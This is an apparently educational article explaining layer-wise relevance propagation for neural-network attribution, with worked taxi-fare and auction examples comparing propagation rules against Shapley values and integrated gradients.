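# Layer-wise relevance propagation: how it redistributes a prediction and when its disentanglement assumption fails

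## What does layer-wise relevance propagation try to explain?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains one output of a neural network at a time. It takes the number that the network computes for a particular input, such as a photograph or the description of a house, and passes it back through the network until every input feature (a pixel, a word, the floor area) has a share of it, called relevance. A feature's relevance is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, and researchers have since applied it to text, video, environmental forecasting and language models.

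### Networks, classifiers and regression models

In a feed-forward network, numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and leave at the other end, without loops. Each layer consists of neurons. Neuron k takes the number a_j that each neuron j of the layer below puts out, multiplies it by a weight w_jk, adds up the products and adds a constant of its own, the bias b_k. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero:

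a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k)

The result a_k is the neuron's activation. Suppose the neuron receives activations of 2 and 1, with weights 3 and −4 and a bias of 1. The sum is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the neuron outputs 3. If the second activation rises to 2, the sum falls to −1 and the neuron outputs 0. Training sets the weights and biases. After that, only the activations change from one input to the next.

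Even small networks of this kind are hard to interpret. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained one that takes a world map of a year's temperatures (10,512 numbers) and estimates the global mean temperature without that year's chance fluctuations. It has only two hidden layers, of eight and five ReLU neurons. Even so, it has more than 84,000 weights, and which of them matter for a given map depends on which neurons output zero.

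Their network is a regression model, so its output is a quantity, here in degrees Celsius. A classifier instead outputs a score for a category such as "cat", and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The two can share the same architecture up to the last neuron, but their outputs mean different things, which matters a good deal for an explanation. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, point out one advantage of regression, which is that if the shares add up to the output, they have the same unit as the output. A feature's share of a predicted price is then in dollars, whereas a share of a classifier's score is an abstract number that people mostly use to colour a picture.

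### Attribution and sensitivity

LRP is an attribution method, meaning that it gives each input feature a score for its part in one particular output. The idea is easiest to see in a linear model,

f(x) = Σ w_i x_i + b

where x_i is the value of feature i and w_i its weight. To attribute an output, one picks a reference point x̃, an input to compare with, and scores each feature by

R_i = w_i (x_i − x̃_i)

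The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̃), and the bias b drops out because it is the same on both sides.

An invented taxi fare consists of a base charge of 4 euros, plus 5 euros per suitcase and 1 euro per kilometre, minus 2 euros per voucher. A passenger with one suitcase and two vouchers rides ten kilometres and pays 15 euros. The table shows attributions for that fare relative to an empty trip (all features zero, fare 4 euros) and relative to a more ordinary one (ten kilometres, no suitcase, one voucher, fare 12 euros).

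| Feature | Weight | Value on this trip | Share relative to the empty trip | Share relative to the 12-euro trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcases | +5 | 1 | +5 | +5 |
| Kilometres | +1 | 10 | +10 | 0 |
| Vouchers | −2 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Sum | | | +11 | +3 |

The weight column gives each feature's sensitivity, which is how much the fare would change if the feature went up by one. The suitcase has the highest sensitivity, but distance contributes the most to the fare above the base charge because its value is so large. Unlike sensitivity, attribution also varies from trip to trip.

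Image classifiers show the same contrast. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Sensitivity analysis highlights the flowers, since changing those pixels could uncover more of the bird and raise the score for "rooster". An attribution should instead highlight the evidence for a rooster, which is its red comb and wattle. The two kinds of score can be almost uncorrelated. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a model of chaos. They found correlations of −0.08 to 0.02 between sensitivities and the signed scores of a group of attribution methods that includes LRP.

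The last two columns of the table differ only in the reference point, yet the kilometres get the largest share in the first and none in the second. Both columns are correct, because the ten kilometres explain why the fare is well above the base charge but not why it is higher than the fare for another ten-kilometre ride. Mamalakis and colleagues stress that even the seemingly obvious answer, weight times value, is correct only if the reference point is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual candidates for a reference point: a vector of zeros, the average input, a draw from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image.

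A reference point is an input, while a reference value, written ỹ, is an output that several reference points can share. A fare of 12 euros also buys eight kilometres without luggage or vouchers. Relative to that trip the shares are +5, +2 and −4, which again add up to 3 but assign different amounts to distance and vouchers. Asking why the fare is 15 euros and not 12 therefore doesn't determine the attribution, at least for methods that work from a reference point.

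LRP explains what a model computed, and the model may be wrong. Its attributions are not causal claims about the world. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from the effect of an outside intervention, and estimating that effect would require assumptions about how the data were generated.

### What the other methods need

A nonlinear model has no single weight per feature, so the shares have to come from somewhere else. The most direct way is to remove a feature and see what happens to the output. The effect of a removal depends on which other features are still there, however. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, deals with this by averaging over all the possibilities. For d features it is

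R_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(x_{S∪{i}}) − f(x_S) ]

Here S ranges over all subsets of the features that exclude i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The input x_S has the features in S at their actual values and all others at their reference values. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i is added to S. The first is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

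The Shapley value works for any model, and Letzgus and colleagues treat it as the theoretically best-founded of the methods because it is the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, such as giving nothing to a feature that has no effect. Computing it exactly soon becomes impractical because each additional feature doubles the number of subsets, from 1,024 with ten features to more than a million with twenty. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for most problems at 15 or 20 features, so a map of 10,512 temperatures requires sampling or other approximations. Many of the half-and-half inputs are also unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output for them may mean little.

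Gradient methods don't need to evaluate subsets of features. The gradient ∂f/∂x_i is the slope of the output with respect to feature i, and one backward pass computes the slopes for all features. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives an attribution called gradient times input, which on a linear model is weight times value. This method fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets an attribution of zero even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

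Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the reference point to the input:

R_i = (x_i − x̃_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x̃). Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 calls to the network are enough, far fewer than computing the Shapley value requires. The method needs a reference point and a model with usable gradients.

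Integrated gradients can also disagree with the Shapley value when both use the same reference point. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the reference point is 0 and 0. Along the straight line from the reference point to the inputs, the first number is always smaller, so integrated gradients assign it the entire output of 1. The Shapley value gives each number ½, because changing either one alone from its reference value leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

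LRP is a third approach, which uses the network's internal computations. It starts with the output and divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons in the layer below, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. This requires access to the weights and activations, and the model must be a neural network or be rewritable as one. One forward and one backward pass produce the whole explanation (Samek and Müller, 2019, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*), so the method is practical for networks with thousands of inputs.

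LRP also doesn't require the user to choose a reference point. Higgs and colleagues rightly object that LRP still uses references, because its formula for dividing relevance implies one for each neuron, which the user doesn't see. LRP also divides relevance along the network's own connections, so it relies on these being reasonably disentangled, with separate effects on the output running through separate neurons.

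### From image classifiers to prices and temperatures

The hidden reference caused no problem for the task Bach and colleagues had in mind. Their classifiers output a score that is positive when the object is judged present and negative when it is judged absent, so zero represents maximal uncertainty. Explaining why a score is what it is "and not zero" therefore explains why the classifier decided at all, which is what most people want to know about a classifier. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) describe the method's aim in just those terms.

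LRP soon proved useful on classifiers. Samek and Müller describe how explanations of a winning entry in an image recognition competition showed that the model recognised horses by a copyright watermark. Many of the horse pictures carried this watermark, and the organisers had overlooked it for years. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) continues the search for such false cues. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope images of tissue, includes LRP but warns that its results depend on the choice of propagation rule.

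Researchers have more recently applied LRP to language models. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use it to find the components of a model that carry out a given task, and *CRANE* (2026) uses it to find neurons that serve a particular language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses relevance scores to help reduce invented content while the model is running.

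Researchers have largely applied the explanation tools developed for classification to regression without changing them. Higgs and colleagues review applications to daily streamflow, Arctic sea ice drift and air pollution. In the pollution study, a small subset of the inputs received about 80% of the relevance, and a network retrained on only that subset forecast about as well as before. Plain LRP can therefore work well for identifying useful inputs to a regression model.

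Explaining why a regression model's output has the value it has is difficult because the model has no decision boundary to serve as a reference point. Zero may not be a useful one, since 0°C is the freezing point of water rather than a neutral state of the climate, and few people want to know why a house costs more than nothing. Mamalakis and colleagues show how much the explanation depends on the reference point. Their network estimated 15.4°C for the map of 2022. They attributed that estimate several times, using integrated gradients and an approximation of the Shapley value, and changed only the reference point.

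When the reference input is all zeros, for which the network's output is close to 0°C, the shares add up to 15.4 degrees and lie mostly between 55° south and 55° north. In effect, they explain why the Earth is above freezing. When the reference is the average map of 1850 to 1880, for which the output is 14.1°C, the shares add up to only 1.3 degrees. The Himalayas, which hardly figured before, now stand out along with eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean, while many regions of the deep tropics fade. When the reference is the map of 2025, which is 0.3 degrees warmer than 2022, the shares are small and add up to a negative number. Someone studying global warming would want the attribution that uses the 1850 to 1880 average, and would learn almost nothing about warming from the one that uses zeros.

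Letzgus and colleagues conclude that the reference value is part of the question and that the user has to supply it. In their example, an item is valued at 1,200 dollars but usually costs 1,000, so the user wants to explain the 200-dollar difference, f(x) − ỹ. With the Shapley value or integrated gradients, the user can look for an input for which the model predicts 1,000 dollars and compare with that, though there may be many such inputs. LRP would spare the user that choice, but plain LRP fixes the reference value at zero, so it explains the full 1,200 dollars instead of the difference.

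## How is a prediction passed back from the output to the inputs?

LRP starts once the network has computed a prediction and the activations of all its neurons. It sets the relevance of the output neuron to the prediction f(x) and then works down one layer at a time. At each step, every neuron k divides its relevance R_k among the neurons of the layer below, and each neuron j of that layer adds up what it receives:

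R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_j′ z_j′k) R_k

Here z_jk is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k, which in the simplest case is activation times weight, a_j w_jk. The denominator sums the contributions of all neurons that feed into k, so the fraction is j's share of k's input. If j supplied 30% of k's input, it gets 30% of k's relevance. After the last step, the relevance of each input neuron is the attribution for that feature. With z_jk = a_j w_jk, the formula is the basic rule, or LRP-0. Most other rules change only z_jk or the denominator.

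The fractions of relevance passed back can be negative or larger than 1. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 6 and −4, which add up to 2. The fractions are then 3 and −2, so the neuron that contributed 6 gets a relevance of 6, and the one that contributed −4 gets −4. If the relevance were −2, both signs would flip, because reducing the activation of a neuron that lowers the output raises the output.

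The activation function doesn't appear in the formula. Bach and colleagues point out that once R_k is fixed, only the contributions matter, so the rule also works for neurons whose activation function has no usable slope. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy, which is why the literature contains so many rules.

### Conservation and biases

The main constraint is conservation, meaning that the relevance scores of every layer add up to the explained output. For a network without biases the proof takes two lines:

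Σ_j R_j = Σ_j Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_j′ z_j′k) R_k

= Σ_k R_k (Σ_j z_jk / Σ_j′ z_j′k) = Σ_k R_k

The second line changes the order of summation. The fraction is then 1 for every k, provided no denominator is zero. The output layer has a total relevance of f(x), so every layer below it, including the inputs, has the same total.

Conservation doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample, a rule that splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. In the 15-euro taxi ride, suitcases add 5 euros, distance adds 10 and vouchers subtract 4. The rule would give them scores of 3.95, 7.89 and 3.16 euros. These add up to 15, but the vouchers appear to have raised the fare.

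Biases break conservation because they also add to a neuron's input, and there is no feature to receive their share. Letzgus and colleagues represent the bias as an additional neuron with a constant activation of 1 and a weight of b_k. The denominator then includes b_k, and the features receive only

Σ_j R_j = Σ_k R_k (1 − b_k / (Σ_j z_jk + b_k))

For the taxi fare, the basic rule gives the same scores as the comparison with an empty trip. The scores add up to 11 euros, and the other 4 go to the bias, which is the base charge. This makes sense because the passenger owes the base charge whatever the trip. In a deep network, however, every layer has biases, and the relevance these biases absorb is hard to interpret.

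Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores the sum. The fare's scores become 6.82, 13.64 and −5.45 euros, so ten kilometres at 1 euro each now account for 13.64 euros. Bach and colleagues also consider dividing the bias equally among the features, which would give 6.33, 11.33 and −2.67 euros. Both sets of scores add up to 15 euros, but only because they attribute the bias to features that did not contribute to it.

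### An auction with two bidders

A network with one hidden layer shows the whole procedure. Two people bid in an auction, and the higher bidder wins and pays the amount of the bid. For bids that aren't negative, three ReLU neurons without biases are enough to compute the price exactly. Writing (·)⁺ for ReLU,

max(x1, x2) = ½(x1 + x2)⁺ + ½(x1 − x2)⁺ + ½(x2 − x1)⁺

One hidden neuron computes the sum of the two bids, another computes bidder 1's lead, and a third computes bidder 2's lead. The larger bid is half the sum plus half the difference. The arithmetic that follows is original to this report, and readers can check it by hand.

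Bidder 1 offers 1,100 dollars and bidder 2 offers 900. The hidden neurons have activations of 2,000, 200 and 0. They contribute 1,000, 100 and 0 to the output, which is therefore 1,100. The output neuron's relevance starts at this value. Because the contributions already add up to 1,100, they are also the relevances of the hidden neurons. The next step divides these relevances between the bidders.

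| Hidden neuron | Relevance | Contribution of bidder 1 | Contribution of bidder 2 | Passed to bidder 1 | Passed to bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the bids | 1,000 | 1,100 | 900 | 550 | 450 |
| Bidder 1's lead | 100 | 1,100 | −900 | 550 | −450 |
| Bidder 2's lead | 0 | −1,100 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,100 | | | 1,100 | 0 |

In the row for bidder 1's lead, the contributions add up to only 200, so bidder 1 gets 1,100/200 = 5.5 times the neuron's relevance and bidder 2 gets −4.5 times, or −450. This cancels the 450 that bidder 2 received from the sum neuron, so the basic rule attributes the entire price to bidder 1.

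A score of zero for bidder 2 is partly justified, since the price would have been the same if bidder 2 had offered 899 or 901. But bidder 2 alone would have produced a price of 900, which is hard to reconcile with a score of zero. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging what each bidder adds to the price over both orders in which the bidders can be added. Starting from an auction without bids, bidder 1 adds 1,100 if added first and 200 if added second, for an average of 650. Bidder 2 adds 900 if added first and nothing if added second, for an average of 450. All of these scores explain why the price is 1,100 rather than zero, and explaining why it isn't 1,000 raises other problems.

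### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

The basic rule gave bidder 2 a score of zero because, in a ReLU network without biases, it produces the same scores as gradient times input. At these bids, the price rises by one dollar for each dollar bidder 1 adds and doesn't change with bidder 2's bid, so the gradient is (1, 0). Multiplying each component by the corresponding bid gives scores of 1,100 and 0.

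The proof shows that R_j = a_j ∂f/∂a_j for every neuron. This is true of the output neuron, where both sides are f(x). Suppose it is true of the neurons k in some layer. If k is active, ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so the denominator Σ_j′ z_j′k is equal to the activation a_k and cancels:

(a_j w_jk / a_k) · a_k ∂f/∂a_k = a_j w_jk ∂f/∂a_k

If k is inactive, its activation is zero. It has no relevance to pass on, and the gradient doesn't flow through it either. Adding up over the active neurons and applying the chain rule gives

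R_j = a_j Σ_k w_jk ∂f/∂a_k = a_j ∂f/∂a_j

so the statement is also true of the layer below, and by repetition of the inputs. Two works from 2016, *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), prove the same equivalence for networks with biases, on condition that the denominators include them. Without biases the scores also add up to the output, since such a network satisfies f(x) = Σ_i x_i ∂f/∂x_i, a lemma that *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) uses for a different purpose.

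The equivalence depends on ReLU. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) finds that with other activation functions, LRP follows a modified chain rule, in which the ratio of a neuron's output to its input replaces the activation function's slope. For ReLU the ratio and the slope are the same, 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. For the S-shaped function tanh, the slope at an input of 3 is about 0.01 but the ratio is about 0.33, so LRP still passes relevance through a neuron where the gradient has almost vanished.

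In ReLU networks, LRP has the same weakness as gradient times input where the function is flat. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the hidden neuron outputs 0 at x = 2. The output of 1 comes entirely from the bias, so the bias receives all the relevance and x receives none. A different rule for the lower layer wouldn't help, because no relevance reaches the hidden neuron.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the basic rule as gradient times input because this avoids dividing by small numbers. Standard software for training networks already computes gradients.

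### How small denominators inflate scores

When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is small and the fractions are large. Suppose bidder 2 had offered 1,099 dollars. The neuron for bidder 1's lead would have an activation of 1 and a relevance of 0.5, less than 0.05% of the total, but it would pass 550 to bidder 1 and −549.5 to bidder 2. The final scores would still be 1,100 and 0. If bidder 2 then raised the offer by two dollars to 1,101, the scores would jump to 0 and 1,101, because a neuron with almost no relevance determines which bidder gets half of the price.

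The scores in the auction stay within bounds because the neuron's relevance shrinks along with the denominator. They may not if the denominator differs from the activation, for example when someone leaves out the bias to restore conservation. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 6 and −5.9 and a bias of 1, so its activation is 1.1, and its relevance is also 1.1. With the bias in the denominator, the scores are 6 and −5.9. Without it, the denominator is 0.1 and the scores are 66 and −64.9. These still add up to exactly 1.1, so checking conservation would not reveal the problem. Bach and colleagues noted in 2015 that the relevance a neuron passes on has no upper limit when the denominator can be arbitrarily small.

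Deep networks contain many near-cancellations of this kind, and their effects accumulate from the output back to the inputs. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) show the effect on images in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They trained a network with three fully connected layers on handwritten digits placed on an uneven grey background. The network classified 91% of new images correctly, but the pixels that scored highest under the basic rule gave a poor picture of the digits. The rule also gave disappointing results for VGG-16, a much deeper image classifier.

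### The epsilon rule

The simplest remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator:

R_j = Σ_k [ z_jk / (Σ_j′ z_j′k + ε · sign(Σ_j′ z_j′k)) ] R_k

The constant ε has the same sign as the sum, so it always moves the denominator away from zero. It has little effect on a neuron with a large sum. Neurons whose contributions nearly cancel cause most of the noise, and ε greatly reduces the relevance they pass on.

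Adding ε causes some relevance to be lost. With the original bids of 1,100 and 900, applying a deliberately large ε of 200 to the step from the hidden neurons to the bidders doubles the denominator for bidder 1's lead from 200 to 400, so that neuron passes on 275 and −225 instead of 550 and −450. The sum neuron's denominator rises only from 2,000 to 2,200, and it passes on 500 and 409. The bidders end up with 775 and 184, which leaves 141 dollars of the price assigned to neither. Bach and colleagues observe that a very large ε absorbs all the relevance.

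ε has no natural value. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark for explanations, uses 0.001, Higgs and colleagues use 0.1 for their weather model, and the tissue-image study *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses 1. These numbers aren't comparable, because the effect of ε depends on the size of the denominators. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* cautions that an explicit ε is somewhat arbitrary and can itself add noise or dampen the explanation.

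### The gamma rule

Instead of changing the denominator directly, the gamma rule gives additional weight to positive connections. It keeps the general formula but replaces the contribution by

z_jk = a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺)

where w_jk⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 0 this is the basic rule. As γ grows, the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones, so they no longer cancel and the denominator of an active neuron moves away from zero. Relevance is conserved apart from the part that biases take.

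In the auction, the rule affects only the neuron for bidder 1's lead. It changes nothing at the output neuron, whose weights are all ½, or at the sum neuron, whose weights are both 1. With γ = 1, the contributions to the lead neuron are 1,100 × 2 = 2,200 and −900, which add up to 1,300. Its relevance of 100 therefore splits into 169.2 for bidder 1 and −69.2 for bidder 2, instead of 550 and −450. Adding the 550 and 450 from the sum neuron gives totals of 719.2 and 380.8. With a very large γ, the lead neuron passes 100 to bidder 1 and nothing to bidder 2, so the totals are 650 and 450.

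| Rule | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule (γ = 0) | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 200 in the lower step | 775 | 184 | 959 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | 839 | 261 | 1,100 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 719 | 381 | 1,100 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 10 | 658 | 442 | 1,100 |
| Gamma rule, very large γ | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |
| Shapley value relative to zero bids | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |

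As γ grows, the scores converge to the Shapley values and no longer jump when a different bid becomes the highest. With bids of 1,100 and 1,099, a very large γ gives scores of 550.5 and 549.5. Letzgus and colleagues report that in practice, too, larger values of γ, especially in the lower layers, make explanations more robust and bring them closer to the Shapley value.

The exact match is specific to this network, however. The Shapley value also considers what would have happened without bidder 1, when the neuron for bidder 2's lead would have been active. For the neuron for bidder 1's lead, the Shapley values are 325 for bidder 1 and −225 for bidder 2. For the neuron for bidder 2's lead, they are −225 and 225. The totals are 100 for bidder 1 and 0 for bidder 2. The gamma rule gives the same totals using only the neuron for bidder 1's lead and ignoring the inactive one.

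A very large γ works poorly on the taxi fare. The positive terms are 5 euros for the suitcase, 10 for the distance and 4 for the base charge, and the rule divides the 15-euro fare among them as 3.95, 7.89 and 3.16. The vouchers get nothing, although they lowered the fare by 4 euros. The basic rule gives them −4, which matches their Shapley value because the model is linear. How much to favour positive contributions therefore depends on whether the negative ones are noise or real effects, and the rule provides no way to determine which.

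Higgs and colleagues consider propagation rules that amplify only one side of opposing contributions a particular danger in regression. Weather reflects a balance of opposing tendencies, such as forcing and dissipation, and an explanation that amplifies only one side distorts that balance. Higgs and colleagues accept these rules for narrower questions, such as which inputs actively drive a heatwave.

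### The alpha-beta rule

The alpha-beta rule separates positive and negative contributions altogether. With z⁺ for the positive part of a contribution and z⁻ for the negative part,

R_j = Σ_k ( α z_jk⁺ / Σ_j′ z_j′k⁺ − β z_jk⁻ / Σ_j′ z_j′k⁻ ) R_k, where α − β = 1

Each denominator contains only numbers of the same sign, so no terms cancel and every fraction lies between 0 and 1. The user chooses α and β to set how much the evidence for and against counts. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and the condition α + β = 1, so their β = −1 corresponds to β = 1 in most later work.

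The most common setting, α = 1 and β = 0, passes relevance through positive contributions only. When activations aren't negative, it is the limit of the gamma rule as γ grows. It gives the bidders the same 650 and 450, and the taxi vouchers disappear in the same way. Higgs and colleagues found that in their network, the correlation with gradient times input was 0.95 when every layer used the epsilon rule, and fell to 0.68 when a single layer used this setting instead. The change gave more weight to situations where the predicted values were rising.

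Ignoring negative contributions can assign relevance to a feature that has no effect, which Sarpong and Commey list among the drawbacks of certain rules. For example, a network might have one hidden neuron that computes x1 + x2 and another that computes x2, with an output equal to the first minus the second. For positive inputs, the output is x1, so x2 has no effect. If both inputs are 10, the output is 10. The basic rule assigns all of this relevance to x1, because the positive relevance x2 receives through the first neuron cancels the negative relevance it receives through the second. With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative contribution from the second neuron is ignored, and each input receives 5.

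Setting β above zero brings negative evidence back, but positive and negative relevance can then cancel. Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, applied α = 2 and β = 1 to VGG-16 and traced positive and negative relevance separately. In a photograph of a dog, both were strongest in the same places on the animal. Combining them cancelled most of the relevance and left small positive and negative spots close together. They attribute this to strongly active neurons, which have large positive and negative effects on the layer above and so receive a lot of both kinds of relevance. Bidder 2's 450 and −450 under the basic rule are another example.

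Nam and colleagues assign relevance according to the size of a neuron's influence, then subtract a constant from all active neurons, so that weak ones end up negative. This separates objects from backgrounds much more cleanly. But a negative score then means that a feature mattered little, not that it pushed the output down, so a user can't rely on it to find out what lowered a predicted price.

The rule also fails to conserve relevance at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign. The sum neuron in the auction has no negative contributions, so with α = 2 and β = 1 it would pass on 1,100 and 900, which total twice its relevance. Software has to treat such neurons separately. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that the rule was quite unstable with β ≠ 0 when inputs or weights contained many zeros. This is common with categorical data, where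 each category has its own input and all but one are zero. The paper's experiments used a simpler rule instead, with only positive contributions and a stabiliser of 10⁻¹⁶.

### Different rules at different depths

Since each rule has a weakness, practitioners usually combine them. The tissue-image study uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layer next to the output and the alpha-beta rule in the layers below it, which are convolutional and scan the image for local patterns. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark tests the epsilon and alpha-beta rules alone and in combination. Sarpong and Commey, citing the work that introduced the strategy, write that mixing rules gives explanations more faithful to the model than using any single rule.

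The usual argument for choosing different rules for different layers is that the layers near the input determine what the user sees. Nyiri and Gibaru say the explanation has to be smoother and less noisy there, so the gamma rule is the standard choice, while the upper layers can use either the gamma or the epsilon rule. Letzgus and colleagues also prefer larger values of γ in the lower layers, but Sarpong and Commey describe the gamma rule as one for the upper layers of deep classifiers. These recommendations come mostly from image classification, where a clean picture is a major goal. For a regression model with a few dozen meaningful inputs, smoothness matters less and the sign of each effect matters more.

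Pixels need separate treatment at the very bottom. A black pixel often has the value zero, so its contribution a_j w_jk is zero and it can't receive relevance, even if its blackness was what the classifier responded to. One solution, the box rule, measures each pixel against the lowest and highest values it could have taken, l_j and h_j:

z_jk = x_j w_jk − l_j w_jk⁺ − h_j w_jk⁻

The result is never negative, because a positive weight multiplies the input minus its lowest possible value, and a negative weight multiplies the input minus its highest possible value. The rule needs inputs with known limits, so it works for brightness but not for house prices.

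### Relative LRP and bounds on the scores

Two works from 2025 address the numerical problems more directly. Nyiri and Gibaru remove the denominator that causes them. In a fully connected layer, their relative LRP uses

R_j = (1/N) Σ_k a_j w_jk R_k

where N is the number of neurons in the lower layer. There is nothing to tune, and the only remaining division by a potentially small number occurs in networks with connections that skip layers. The scores add up to the output only after multiplication by a common factor, so the method is meant for comparing features with each other.

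The new method was tested by keeping only the most relevant pixels of each digit image, blackening the rest and checking whether a small convolutional network still recognised the digit. When pixels were ranked by the absolute size of their scores, keeping 5% of them was enough for an accuracy above 98% for every digit. But the established rules also soon exceeded 95% in a similar test, so the experiment showed only a small difference between the methods. It also included only images that the network had classified correctly.

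Removing the denominator also changes what the scores measure. In the auction, relative LRP gives scores in the ratio 1,100² to 900², or 659 and 441 dollars after rescaling to the price. The rule multiplies relevance by an activation at each layer and never divides it out, so strongly active neurons get more relevance than they contributed. The scale of the scores also varies from one input to the next, so a user who wants shares in dollars would have to rescale every explanation, and the rescaled shares would still reflect squared bids.

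Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, keep the existing rules and ask how large their scores can get. They write the fractions of each layer as a matrix, so that the backward pass becomes a product of matrices, much like the computation of a gradient. For the alpha-beta rule in a network with n layers, the scores, measured as multiples of the explained output, lie within a range of width

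2ⁿ⁻¹ (1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹ if β > 0, and 1 if β = 0

This bound doesn't depend on the weights, whereas the corresponding bound for gradients is a product of the sizes of all the weight matrices. With β = 0, each feature's relevance must lie between zero and the whole output. With β = 1, the bound is loose, since ten layers allow a range of 786,432 times the output. Independence from the weights can also be a drawback, because an explanation may stop depending on the upper layers.

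For the gamma rule, Binder and colleagues obtain a bound only if γ is greater than 1 and large enough that, for every neuron with any positive contributions, √γ times those contributions exceeds the size of the negative ones. In the auction, the neuron for bidder 2's lead needs the largest γ. Its contributions are 900 and −1,100, so γ = 1.5 is just large enough. In a deep network, a single neuron whose negative contributions far exceed its positive ones can require a much higher γ.

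Binder and colleagues also measured how quickly explanations stabilise when averaged over altered copies of an image, a common way to reduce noise. They made 25, 50 or 100 copies of each of 1,000 photographs by adding noise or shifting the colours, then compared averages from separate sets of copies. For three image classifiers, the averages differed hundreds to tens of thousands of times more for gradients than for the alpha-beta rule with β = 0. Most of that gap reflects the larger scale of gradient scores. After the scores were normalised, the averages for plain gradients and gradient times input differed about 2 to 9 times as much as those for the alpha-beta rule.

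The gamma rule did less well. On one of the classifiers, a transformer called Swin-V2-Tiny, its normalised averages settled more slowly than those of gradients, even with γ = 1,000. This doesn't contradict the bound, because Binder and colleagues hadn't checked whether γ met their condition. They also don't claim that faster convergence makes one method better than another overall. An average can settle quickly on the wrong scores. For example, the alpha-beta rule would give the taxi vouchers the same wrong scores on every copy of the same trip, so averaging wouldn't correct them.

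## Why does the explanation depend on how the network is built inside?

LRP divides relevance along the connections of one particular network, and many different networks can compute the same function. The auction network described above adds half the sum of the two bids to half the difference between them. A simpler network needs only two hidden neurons, one that copies bidder 2's bid and one that computes bidder 1's lead:

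max(x1, x2) = (x2)⁺ + (x1 − x2)⁺

For bids that aren't negative, the higher bid always equals bidder 2's bid plus bidder 1's lead, and also bidder 1's bid plus bidder 2's lead. The table shows both bidders' scores for bids of 1,100 and 900 dollars, first under the basic rule and then under the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 (the "positive-only rule").

| How the network computes the price | Basic rule | Positive-only rule |
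|---|---|---|
| Half the sum plus half the difference | 1,100 and 0 | 650 and 450 |
| Bidder 2's bid plus bidder 1's lead | 1,100 and 0 | 200 and 900 |
| Bidder 1's bid plus bidder 2's lead | 1,100 and 0 | 1,100 and 0 |

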